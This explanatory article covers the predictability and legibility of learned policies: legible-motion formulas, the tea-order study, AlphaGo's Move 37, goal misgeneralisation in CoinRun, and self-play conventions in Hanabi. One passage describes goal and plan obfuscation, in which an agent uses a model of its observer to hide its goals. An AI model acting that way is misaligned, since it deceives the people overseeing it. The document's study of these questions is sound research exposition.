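# Predictability and Legibility of Learned Policies in Multi-Agent and Adversarial Settings

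## What it means to anticipate or read a learned policy

An agent's behaviour is predictable to an observer who can say what it will do next, and legible to an observer who can tell early on what it is trying to achieve. People make both judgements about each other all the time, but the judgements are harder to make about a machine whose behaviour came from training. For example, engineers who train a neural network to steer a car can read every number in it, but they can't tell from those numbers which way the car will turn at the next roundabout.

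Most definitions of predictability and legibility come from robotics and automated planning, and were written with a person standing beside a moving machine in mind. But many of the best-known learned policies play games, where the observer is usually an opponent, so the terms do not always apply.

### Policies, rewards and other players

In this field, an agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a poker-playing program or the controller of a robot arm. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action, or into probabilities over several actions. In current systems, that rule is usually a neural network, which is learned rather than written by hand.

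*Reinforcement learning* is the usual way to get one. The agent acts, the environment returns a new observation and a number called the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to more. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the target as the expected sum of rewards when the agent starts in state s₀ and follows policy π:

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

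Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The sum has no term for an observer, so training does not favour a transparent policy over a baffling one if both collect the same reward.

When several agents learn in the same environment, each one's learning problem keeps changing because the others keep changing. *Self-play* makes use of this. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself, and lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the areas where it has produced strategies beyond human expertise. The opponent improves as the learner does, and no human opponent is needed.

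Game theory has terms for what such training might arrive at. A *best response* is a policy that earns a player the most against fixed policies of the other players. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only its own policy.

Murphy illustrates equilibrium with the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can stay on course or leave the road. If both stay, both get 0; if both leave, both get 6; if only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver stays and the other leaves. In the third, each driver stays with probability one third (a *mixed strategy*) and earns about 4.67 on average.

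So someone who knows for certain that both drivers are playing an equilibrium still does not know who will swerve. Murphy also points out that an equilibrium does not settle what a player does after a history that equilibrium play never produces. An outsider who meets the policy for the first time may well produce such a history. Knowing that a policy plays optimally therefore helps much less in predicting its behavior than it seems to.

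### Who is watching, and what they need to know

A poker player facing a learned policy wants to predict its next action, or at least the probability of each possible action, and to know in which situations it plays badly. Inferring the policy's goal doesn't help, because everyone at the table is trying to win chips.

Unlike opponents, partners do not want to exploit the agent, and they often do not know which of several tasks it has started. They benefit from learning its goal early enough to begin the complementary part of the work. For example, a partner who learns the goal only when the robot's hand closes on a cup cannot save any time.

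A bystander usually hasn't agreed to interact with a robot and has had no practice with it. Someone who meets a delivery robot in a corridor needs to know within a second or two which side it will pass on, while thinking about something else. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) models the bystander's belief as a probability for each of the robot's possible navigational intents, updated as they watch the robot move.

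The overseer is responsible for the system. They care about the next action mainly as evidence of whether the agent is pursuing the objective it was built for, and of what it would do in situations that have not yet come up. The overseer may also have access to the network itself, which the other three normally lack.

That access lets researchers study the *interpretability of the network*, which concerns the intermediate computation that produces the policy's actions. Legibility, predictability and explicability concern observable behaviour. A child may be able to read a robot's movements even if no researcher understands its network, and tracing a good part of the network's computation may not make the robot's behaviour any less strange to a person in its path.

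### Legibility, predictability, explicability

The standard definitions of legibility and predictability come from Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. Legible motion "enables an observer to quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The observer infers the goal from the action in the first case and the action from the goal in the second, a distinction that Dragan and Srinivasa take from the psychology of how people interpret behaviour. For example, a person who sees somebody pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that they are making coffee, while a person who already knows that somebody wants coffee expects them to go to the grinder.

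Motion can be what an observer expects and still leave its goal unclear. Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate this with handwriting. Friends of a diary's owner would expect it to be in the owner's usual scrawl, but they may be unable to read it. In motion, the conflict arises when two possible goals lie close together. Anybody would expect a direct reach towards the intended object, but most of that movement could equally be the start of a reach towards the other. A hand that swings wide, away from the wrong object, reveals the goal sooner but follows a path nobody would have predicted.

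*Explicability* comes from automated planning, where the agent chooses a sequence of discrete actions rather than a curve through space. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, set out a taxonomy because researchers had been using "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. The taxonomy is based on the *observer model*, which consists of the beliefs, goals, abilities and computing power that the observer attributes to the agent. These may differ from the agent's actual ones. An explicable plan is close to what the observer would expect for a known goal.

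In one of their illustrations, a robot crosses a grid of cells towards a goal straight ahead. The observer expects it to take the straight route, but the robot's protruding arm might hit the wall, so a detour suits it better. An observer who has not thought about the arm would find the detour inexplicable, even though it is sensible given the robot's constraints.

Stated this way, explicability is nearly the same as Dragan and Srinivasa's predictability. Chakraborti and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how few ways of finishing remain plausible to the observer, given the goal and the actions so far. When one path is clearly the most efficient, as in a simple reach across a table, the two definitions pick out the same motion. They differ when several routes are equally good. If a grid has two equally short routes, each is explicable, but the observer cannot tell which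 one the robot will take. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable. A robot may open with a peculiar move that leaves only one way to finish, and the observer can then forecast every remaining step even though the plan made no sense to begin with.

In a broader, everyday sense, "predictability" also means how well someone can forecast an agent's actions using any available method. The forecaster may have a thousand recorded games and no theory of the agent's goals. This sense matters most for opponents and overseers, and an agent can score high on the robotics measure without being predictable in this way.

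Later papers still define legibility differently. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) keeps the two opposed inferences much as Dragan and Srinivasa stated them. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) defines legibility as the extent to which people correctly interpret a message that the robot deliberately sends before it acts, through lights or other signals. A robot that does well by this definition might still do badly by Dragan and Srinivasa's.

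The most ambitious attempt to put the measures on one footing is by Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. Their observer holds a set of candidate models of the agent, each with a probability, and revises those probabilities while watching. One extra candidate stands for "I do not know what this thing is doing". It assigns the same small likelihood to every possible behaviour, and the observer starts out giving it little credence. The three measures then fall out of the same calculation:

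- Explicability is the total probability on all the candidates except the "do not know" one.
- Legibility is the probability on those known candidates that have the agent's true goal (or whichever other feature the agent is trying to convey).
- Predictability is the probability that the observer gives to the continuation that the agent will in fact carry out.

The candidates that count towards legibility are a subset of those that count towards explicability, so behaviour that pushes the observer into "I do not know" cannot be legible either. Earlier definitions allowed a plan to be both thoroughly odd and perfectly legible. Predictability is not constrained in this way, since even a puzzled observer can see that a robot halfway down a dead-end corridor has only one way to go.

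Sreedharan and colleagues tested some of these ideas by showing crowd workers maps of an office robot's route. In one comparison, people found the same kind of detour slightly more surprising on a map that offered more near-direct alternatives, rating it 8.2 against 7.6 on a scale up to 10, from 22 usable answers. People seem to judge a route partly by comparing it with better ones the robot could have taken, though the effect is small and only just reached statistical significance. In another comparison, people were about equally surprised whether a route suited two possible goals or only one. The theory predicts that result, but with about thirty people in each group, finding no difference is only weak evidence that none exists.

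An agent with a model of its observer can use the same mathematics to hide its goals and plans as to reveal them. Chakraborti and colleagues describe goal obfuscation, in which the agent acts so that as many goals as possible remain plausible, as the inverse of legibility, and plan obfuscation as the inverse of predictability.

### Putting numbers on a path

Dragan and Srinivasa turn the definitions into formulas by assuming that observers expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently. The cost of a path as the observer sees it, C, is simply its length in the most basic case. A path slightly worse than the best would not greatly surprise observers, so the model assigns each path a probability proportional to exp(−C), which falls exponentially as the cost rises.

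Now suppose the robot has started at S and reached some point Q, and the observer wants to know which goal G it is making for. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior probability of each goal, P(G), by the probability of seeing this beginning if G were the goal. That second quantity is the share of all paths from S to G, weighted by exp(−C), that begin in the observed way. Adding up every possible path is hopeless in general. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each such sum by its largest contributor, the cheapest path, and arrive at

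P(G | path to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path to Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

where V_G(Q) is the least cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) the least cost of getting there from the start. The top of the fraction prices a trip to G that begins with the motion just seen. The bottom prices the best trip to G. Each goal therefore scores according to how much the robot would have wasted so far if that goal were the real one. The symbol ∝ means that the scores still have to be divided by their total, so that they add up to one.

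The predictability score of a complete path is exp(−C). These scores are tiny and depend on the distance to the goal, so it is more useful to score a path relative to the one with the lowest C, using exp(−(C − C_min)). This relative score is 1 for the expected path and falls towards 0 as the path becomes less efficient.

The two scores can conflict. Suppose a robot is going to R, one of two possible goals, L and R. The goals are equally likely beforehand, and the minimum cost of reaching each from the start is 10.

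| | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 4 | 4.5 |
| Least remaining cost to R | 6 | 6.3 |
| Least remaining cost to L | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Probability of R | about 0.60 | about 0.88 |
| Total cost to R | 10 | 10.8 |
| Relative predictability | 1 | about 0.45 |

On the direct path, R scores exp(−4 − 6 + 10) = 1, since the robot has wasted nothing if R is the goal. L scores exp(−4 − 6.4 + 10) = exp(−0.4), about 0.67, because the robot would have wasted very little even if L were the goal. Dividing R's score by the total of 1.67 gives R a probability of 0.60, so after 40% of the trip the observer's guess is only slightly better than a coin toss.

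The exaggerated path bends away from L. R now scores exp(−0.8), about 0.45, and L scores exp(−2.8), about 0.06, so the probability of R is 0.45 divided by 0.51, or 0.88. The total cost is 10.8 instead of 10, and relative predictability drops to exp(−0.8), about 0.45.

The cost of the path so far appears in both goals' scores and cancels. With equal priors and equal starting costs, the odds of R against L are exp(V_L(Q) − V_R(Q)), so they depend only on how much greater the remaining cost to L is than the remaining cost to R. That difference is 0.4 on the direct path and 2 on the exaggerated one, which gives odds of about 1.5 to 1 and 7.4 to 1.

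The units of cost also matter because they determine how strictly the observer expects efficiency. Sreedharan and colleagues represent this with a multiplier β on the cost. At β = 0, the observer considers every path equally likely, and as β grows without limit, it expects only the most efficient paths. Setting β to one half in the example lowers the two probabilities to about 0.55 and 0.73 and raises the relative predictability of the exaggerated path to 0.67. A single number of this kind is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the scale came from, though the ordering of the two paths is less sensitive to the scale.

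Dragan and Srinivasa define a path's legibility as the average probability an observer assigns to the true goal along the path, with more weight on early moments because every successful path becomes clear in the end. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same score.

### The tea-order study

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the way a robot moves can help a person get a job done. Eighteen people from the local community, most without a technical background, filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Participants could not usefully start until they could tell which cup the robot was reaching for.

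Each round had four orders. The two candidate cups stood well apart in the first order, but close together and further from the robot in the third, which made the third the more demanding test. Participants could identify the second and fourth cups by elimination. Every participant did three rounds, one for each way the robot moved, and the researchers balanced the sequence of rounds across the group.

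*Functional* motion came from a standard planner that searches for any collision-free route. *Predictable* motion minimised cost, and *legible* motion maximised the probability of the true goal under the formula above. All the motions took the same time. The researchers generated a few functional paths and kept the least legible, to bring out cases where such a planner misleads by accident. Functional motion's poor results are therefore close to a worst case and are weak evidence of its average performance.

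The main measure was coordination time, from the robot's first movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. On the ambiguous order, it was 33% shorter with legible than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Functional motion was by far the slowest. On the unambiguous order, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as expected from the theory, because exaggeration doesn't help when the direct path is already clear.

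The saving was smaller over the whole task. Fifteen of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible than with predictable motion, but the average difference was no longer statistically significant. Video recordings suggest that some participants lost time because they did not quite trust their reading of the motion. They guessed the cup correctly and began collecting early, but then looked back at the robot to check.

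One participant got almost no benefit from any of the motion planning and did not need it. He noticed that the cups came in the same order each round, and in his last round, which happened to use functional motion, he coordinated almost immediately. This was prediction in the wide sense, based on a pattern in earlier rounds, and it worked even though functional motion was the least legible of the three types.

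Legible motion scored significantly higher than predictable motion when participants were asked which version they had been fastest with, found easiest and preferred, and 12 of the 18 preferred it overall. Both scored well above functional motion on the longer questionnaires about fluency, trust, safety and similar qualities. Legible motion also tended to score higher than predictable motion on these questionnaires, but the difference was not significant.

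Dragan and colleagues had expected participants to rate the legible motion as clearer and the predictable motion as closer to what they expected. Instead, participants tended to rate the legible motion higher on both counts, and the two sets of ratings were strongly correlated (0.91). Some called the exaggerated, legible reach "direct" or "efficient", and some wrongly described the straight, predictable one as heading for the other cup first. The researchers interpreted this as rationalisation, in which people found one motion easier to work with and concluded that it was what they would have expected.

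In an online check of this idea, 16 people pictured the motion they expected, then watched videos of the two motions and chose the better match. With no cup to guess, they picked the predictable motion about 70% of the time. So people do expect a direct reach, but taking part in the task seems to overwrite that expectation. This is a problem for measuring predictability by questionnaire, because asking people afterward whether a machine behaved as expected may mostly measure whether it was easy to work with.

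Participants also saw purpose in the functional motion, although it came from a random search. They said the robot was "searching", had its own agenda, or had "tricked" them. People watching an agent act attribute a goal to it before they have good evidence for one.

The study is small, with one ambiguous scene in one laboratory, and all three motions came from planners given an explicit goal rather than from a learned policy. It is good evidence that early clues to a goal help a person coordinate, but it does not show whether a learned policy would give such clues.

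### What the formulas take for granted

The goal-inference formula needs a complete list of goals. The probabilities across that list must add up to one, so all the probability goes to listed goals, however strange the motion. For example, if a wild detour on the way to R wastes 6 units of cost and leaves L 6 units further away than R, the formula gives R a probability of 99.8%, although a person watching would by then suspect a fault.

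Adding the "do not know" candidate fixes this. Suppose, for illustration, that it scores 0.01 for every path, while each listed goal scores 0.5 if the robot has wasted nothing. The probability of R then drops only from 0.88 to about 0.85 for the modest exaggeration in the table, but it drops to about 0.11 for the wild detour, with nearly all the rest on "do not know". Dragan and Srinivasa also noticed this problem, and they limit how far the robot may exaggerate.

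People do use the extra option when they have it. In their third comparison, Sreedharan and colleagues showed workers a robot that might be fetching coffee or mail, said that it might also have other tasks, and drew a plant and a trash bin on the map. When the robot took a roundabout route that ruled out the mail, which the older formula would count as strong evidence for coffee, 27 of 30 people answered that it was after neither. Of 31 people shown a sensible route to the coffee, 28 named the coffee. These results show that a path that is legible when the list of goals is fixed can stop being legible when other goals are possible. However, the instructions and extra objects strongly encouraged the answer "neither", so the study does not measure how often people would think of it unprompted.

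The other assumption is that observers expect efficiency and the designer knows what they count as efficient. Dragan and Srinivasa tested their two scores with 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a human arm and HERB, a two-armed robot. The path with the higher legibility score let people name the goal sooner, though the effect was small. The path with the higher predictability score matched people's expectations better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB.

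To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came in from the side. Another thought the robot moved one joint at a time. A third expected it to grasp the bottle from above. All five still expected sensible behaviour, but they disagreed about what would be sensible for a body like HERB's. A formula with a single C cannot represent this disagreement.

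An observer's expectations are easy to model for a motion such as reaching across a table. Chakraborti and colleagues note that one can reasonably assume people expect short paths in motion, but that for tasks made of many discrete choices, researchers have had to learn the observer's expectations from human feedback. They add that expectations vary so much that a crowd's average may not fit any particular person. Expectations are even harder to model for a policy trained to play a complicated game. Spectators already know that its final goal is to win, but they would like to know the intermediate aim behind a strange move. Nobody has a list of possible intermediate aims or an agreed way to score the ways of reaching each one.

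## Why successful training can produce unexpected behaviour

A policy that earns high rewards can still act unexpectedly, even without an opponent to fool or a partner to work with. Several actions may be equally good under the reward, or the agent may evaluate consequences that the observer cannot. The agent may also have learned a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training, or chance may have decided between actions it valued almost equally.

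### When several actions are equally good

Suppose a robot on a grid has to reach a point five squares to the right and five squares up. The shortest trip takes ten steps, and any five of them can be the steps to the right, so there are 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 shortest paths. If the reward depends only on the number of steps, all 252 are optimal. An observer who knows the goal and that the robot acts optimally, and who treats the paths as equally likely, has a 1 in 252 chance of predicting the robot's path.

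Since the reward doesn't account for observers, five steps right and then five up scores the same as a zigzag that is harder to follow. Which path the policy learns might depend on the random numbers that set the network's initial weights, or on which path happened to earn a reward first, and neither is related to what a person would expect.

The observer can still predict where the robot will end up and that it will never step left or down. If they forecast one step at a time and always guess the direction with more steps left, they get about 6.5 of the ten steps right on average, because the robot has fewer choices towards the end. If the policy always does the same thing in the same square, watching one trip is enough to predict the next. A small penalty for turning would leave only two optimal paths, but a designer would have to think of adding it.

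Real environments have far more ties and near-ties between paths than a grid does. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. A reward for reaching the state does not distinguish these paths from the others.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the holder of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, DeepMind's chief executive recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). About a hundred moves later, that stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

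Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations and that no experienced human would have played there. AlphaGo first learned plausible moves from expert games, then improved by playing against itself. During a match, it searched the most promising lines and chose the move most likely to win.

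Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that a move humans were so unlikely to play must have had a very high estimated value for AlphaGo to choose it. The estimate combined the output of a network that judged positions with the results of quick simulated games played to the end. The commentators had access to neither, so they had to rely on their knowledge of how people play.

For this move, that knowledge gave a worse forecast than a uniform guess. Someone who knew nothing about Go and thought all of the roughly 325 empty points equally likely would have given the move a probability of about 1 in 325, some thirty times the probability from the model of human play. Expert knowledge surely gives better forecasts on most moves, but it fails when a move's merit depends on something the experts have not worked out.

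### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than some lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and would have guessed the same move for both in any position. The belief is still testable, because it predicts that the game will end in one of the vast number of winning positions for Kasparov. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn, but can confidently predict that they will arrive.

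Both predictions depend on knowing what the agent is trying to achieve and that it is capable of achieving it. Neither requires the agent to be very intelligent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat without knowing when the heating will come on. This objection makes the argument somewhat less mysterious, but the conclusion still holds, because the same reasoning works for any system that reliably corrects itself towards a known target.

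Yampolskiy goes further and argues that nobody can predict exactly and consistently what a superintelligence (a system smarter than any person) will do, even if they know its final goals. He offers a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

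At most, this shows that no unaided person can predict *every* decision. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when only one move is legal. Someone with a copy of a deterministic program can predict its output by running it, without being as clever as the program. Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty* adds that the argument can break down in very simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, for example, people already know the best play, so a superhuman player could not surprise them with a better move.

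Yampolskiy concedes that statistical forecasts can beat chance and that people can often predict an overall outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. For example, the developers of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, did not know its moves in advance, but they knew it would try to win.

His rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence is harder to defend. The grid robot is not clever, yet its behaviour is hard to predict. Lee Sedol lost the match, but Google gave his move 78 in the fourth game the same 1 in 10,000 probability.

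Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability means completely safe AI will never be possible. The proof does not support this, because safety often depends on limits to behaviour rather than on exact actions. A robot arm bolted to a bench cannot hit a person standing beyond its reach, whatever its policy. Yampolskiy quotes opposing views, including Michael Nielsen's suggestion that the laws of physics can exclude some futures even when the agent is far smarter than people.

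*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses observations of an agent to derive bounds on what it will do. The bounds fail if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed but the nature of the change is left open. In the worst case, the agent could interpret the change in any way, and the paper proves that its choices are then unpredictable. The obstacle is missing information about the change, so it would remain even if the agent were no smarter than the observer.

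### A different goal that fitted the training data

Yudkowsky's argument applies only if we know the agent's goal. In chess, the rules define that goal, but an agent trained on a reward may end up pursuing something else that earned the same reward in training. The best-known demonstration is several years old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses it as an example.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers later moved it to random reachable places, the agents still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored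 the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The success rate alone can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because agents often run into the coin on their way past. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive and not getting stuck.

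Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent scores badly in a new environment because it acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward. To separate it from incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The first sum adds up how likely the path is under each possible goal R, weighted by how plausible that goal was beforehand. The second does the same for arbitrary policies d that need not have any goal, so its role is similar to that of the "do not know" candidate in Sreedharan and colleagues' account. In a grid world small enough to compute both sums, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

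The misgeneralising agent looks purposeful, and its behaviour in the test levels is quite legible, since it plainly heads for the right-hand end. But nobody could have told from the training levels which goal it had learned, because with the coin at the end, an agent that pursues the coin takes the same path as one that just moves right.

Even "the end of the level" was an imprecise description of what the system had learned to pursue. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the *critic*, the part of the training system that estimates future reward, had learned a different substitute for the intended goal. It gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

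Agents in other games also learned substitutes for the intended goal. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it took the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. It had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

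A small amount of variety in training can greatly improve goal generalisation. In CoinRun, placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels was enough to do this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach the intended goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1% of training levels distinguish the intended goal from the substitute. A policy that pursues the substitute everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can stop at that policy. The paper's theorem shows only that this can happen, so it does not conflict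 with the good result at 2% in CoinRun.

One proposed remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to have an adversary choose the training levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score. If a policy ignores the intended goal, the adversary keeps choosing levels that expose the failure. With ideal training, this provably keeps the shortfall small on every available level. Existing methods of this kind did better than ordinary training in grid worlds, but still sometimes misgeneralised. The approach also assumes that designers can train on levels that expose the failure and reward the right behaviour there.

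If nothing in training tells two goals apart, the agent may learn either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a more general version of this point. The agent's choice can still be predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. Giving each object a single score correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, which object an agent would reach more often. They also built a simple model that predicted preferences with good accuracy from the training history alone.

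These agents generally followed shape more than colour, unlike the agent that chose the yellow gem, which followed colour. Predicting how one kind of agent will generalise may therefore require data from similar agents in similar environments. The environments here were all toy mazes.

### Close decisions, seeds and small changes in the input

Suppose a policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, and two actions have true values of 10.00 and 9.99. If estimation error favours the worse action by more than 0.01, the policy picks that action and loses 0.01 in value. The closer the true values are, the smaller the error needed to change the choice and the less value the policy loses. An agent's actions can therefore change often with little effect on its average reward.

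Camera noise or a different *seed* could cause such an error. The seed is the number that determines the random choices made during training, including the initial weights. When copies of an agent learn together, these chance effects can become conventions that outside partners do not share.

Average scores also hide differences in where agents fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with systems that all succeed 62.5% of the time. One system's successes can be predicted well from how winding the conditions are, and another's from how foggy they are, while two others show no simple pattern. Someone choosing by average score would have no reason to prefer the systems whose failures they could anticipate.

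Few recent studies directly measure how often equally successful training runs lead to different actions, and the related evidence is mixed. Langosco and colleagues saw the same misgeneralised behaviour across several seeds, so the goal their agents learned did not depend on chance. Brown and Young, however, found that when two goals shared a colour or shape, swapping the order in which an agent learned them could significantly change its final preferences.

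Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, studied separate policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but rely on different input features. Combinations of these policies were more robust to changed conditions than single policies were. Combining them would probably not have helped if they had all kept acting alike when conditions changed, so matching behaviour in familiar situations is limited evidence of matching behaviour elsewhere.

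### Good surprises and bad ones

A surprising action can be better than what people expected, like Move 37, or wrong, like the CoinRun agent running past the coin. At the time, an observer sees only an action they thought unlikely, and their interpretation depends on what they already believe about the agent.

Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which draws each move at random from the probabilities a person would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. The person's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players. But an unlikely move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good, while an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably bad.

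An observer needs very strong trust in an agent to conclude that a strange move is an insight rather than a fault. Suppose the observer thinks a policy is sound in 99% of situations and faulty in 1%. Suppose also that a sound policy makes a move this strange once in 1,000 times, and a faulty one once in 10. The move is then about as likely to be a fault as an insight, because 0.99 × 0.001 and 0.01 × 0.1 are almost equal. If the observer's initial trust is 99.9% instead, an insight is about ten times as likely as a fault.

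The Seoul match included cases of both kinds. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) described AlphaGo's reply to Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, move 79, as a mistake. AlphaGo lost that game. He wrote that an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game had looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won the fifth game, but this does not show that the move was good, because a strong player can win after a bad move.

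A good track record is also least informative where bad surprises are most likely. The record comes from familiar situations, while goal misgeneralisation appears in unfamiliar ones where the agent is still skilled. The CoinRun agent clears every obstacle on its way past the coin, so a spectator who judges it by its skill has good reason to think it is working as intended.

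## Conventions that outside partners do not share

Here, a *convention* is an arbitrary agreement that works only if everyone involved follows it. For example, drivers can keep left, as in Britain, or right, as in France, as long as everyone on the same road does the same. Agents that learn together form conventions easily because they are rewarded for agreeing, whatever they agree on. A partner who joins later knows the rules of the game but has not learned these conventions.

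### How two copies settle on a lever

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to illustrate the problem. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one lever. If they pull the same lever, they get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a payoff of 1.0 and one has a payoff of 0.9.

Suppose an agent learns this game with a copy of itself. At first it pulls each lever about a tenth of the time, but its random initial weights make some levers slightly more likely than others. Say it pulls lever 4 with probability 0.12. The copy does the same, so pulling lever 4 earns 0.12 on average, while a lever with probability 0.10 earns 0.10, or 0.09 if it is the odd one. Training therefore makes both agents more likely to pull lever 4, which raises its average reward further, until both always pull it and score 1.0, the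 highest score in the game.

A second training run with a different seed might settle on lever 7 in the same way and also score 1.0. But an agent from the first run paired with one from the second would score 0, because they pull different levers. If separately trained agents are equally likely to settle on any of the nine better levers, two of them match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. They would always earn 0.9 if both pulled the odd lever, but self-play that maximises the team's score never chooses it, because an agent paired with a copy of itself can earn 1.0 with any of the other levers.

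The self-play score cannot show this because it only measures how well an agent coordinates with itself. Researchers therefore also measure *cross-play* by pairing agents from separate training runs. The wider problem of playing well with a new partner, without practice or prior discussion, is called *zero-shot coordination*. Sometimes it has no good solution. If all ten levers gave a reward of 1.0, two strangers could do no better than choose at random, for an average reward of 0.1. The odd lever helps because both players can identify it from the rules alone.

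### Hanabi: 24 points with a copy, 2.5 with a stranger

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players lay down cards of five colours, each colour in order from 1 to 5. They see their partner's hand but not their own. By spending a token from a limited supply, a player can point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Because hints are scarce, good players follow conventions that give a hint meaning beyond its literal content. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that its newest card was playable, a convention no person would immediately understand.

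Hu and colleagues trained twelve Hanabi agents with each of four methods, varying the seed and network design, and had every pair play 10,000 games. SAD, the base method, was the best available at the time for training Hanabi agents.

| Training method | Average score with own training partner | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
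| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score nearly the same in the first column but differ by almost 20 points in the second. In one mismatched pair of SAD agents, the first hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other learned agents also did badly with partners from separate runs, scoring only slightly above zero in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019).

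The extra task, predicting whether a card was playable, discardable or unknown, helped more than Other-Play when each was used alone. Hu and colleagues think the task encouraged agents to act on what the hints literally establish, which is the same for every partner.

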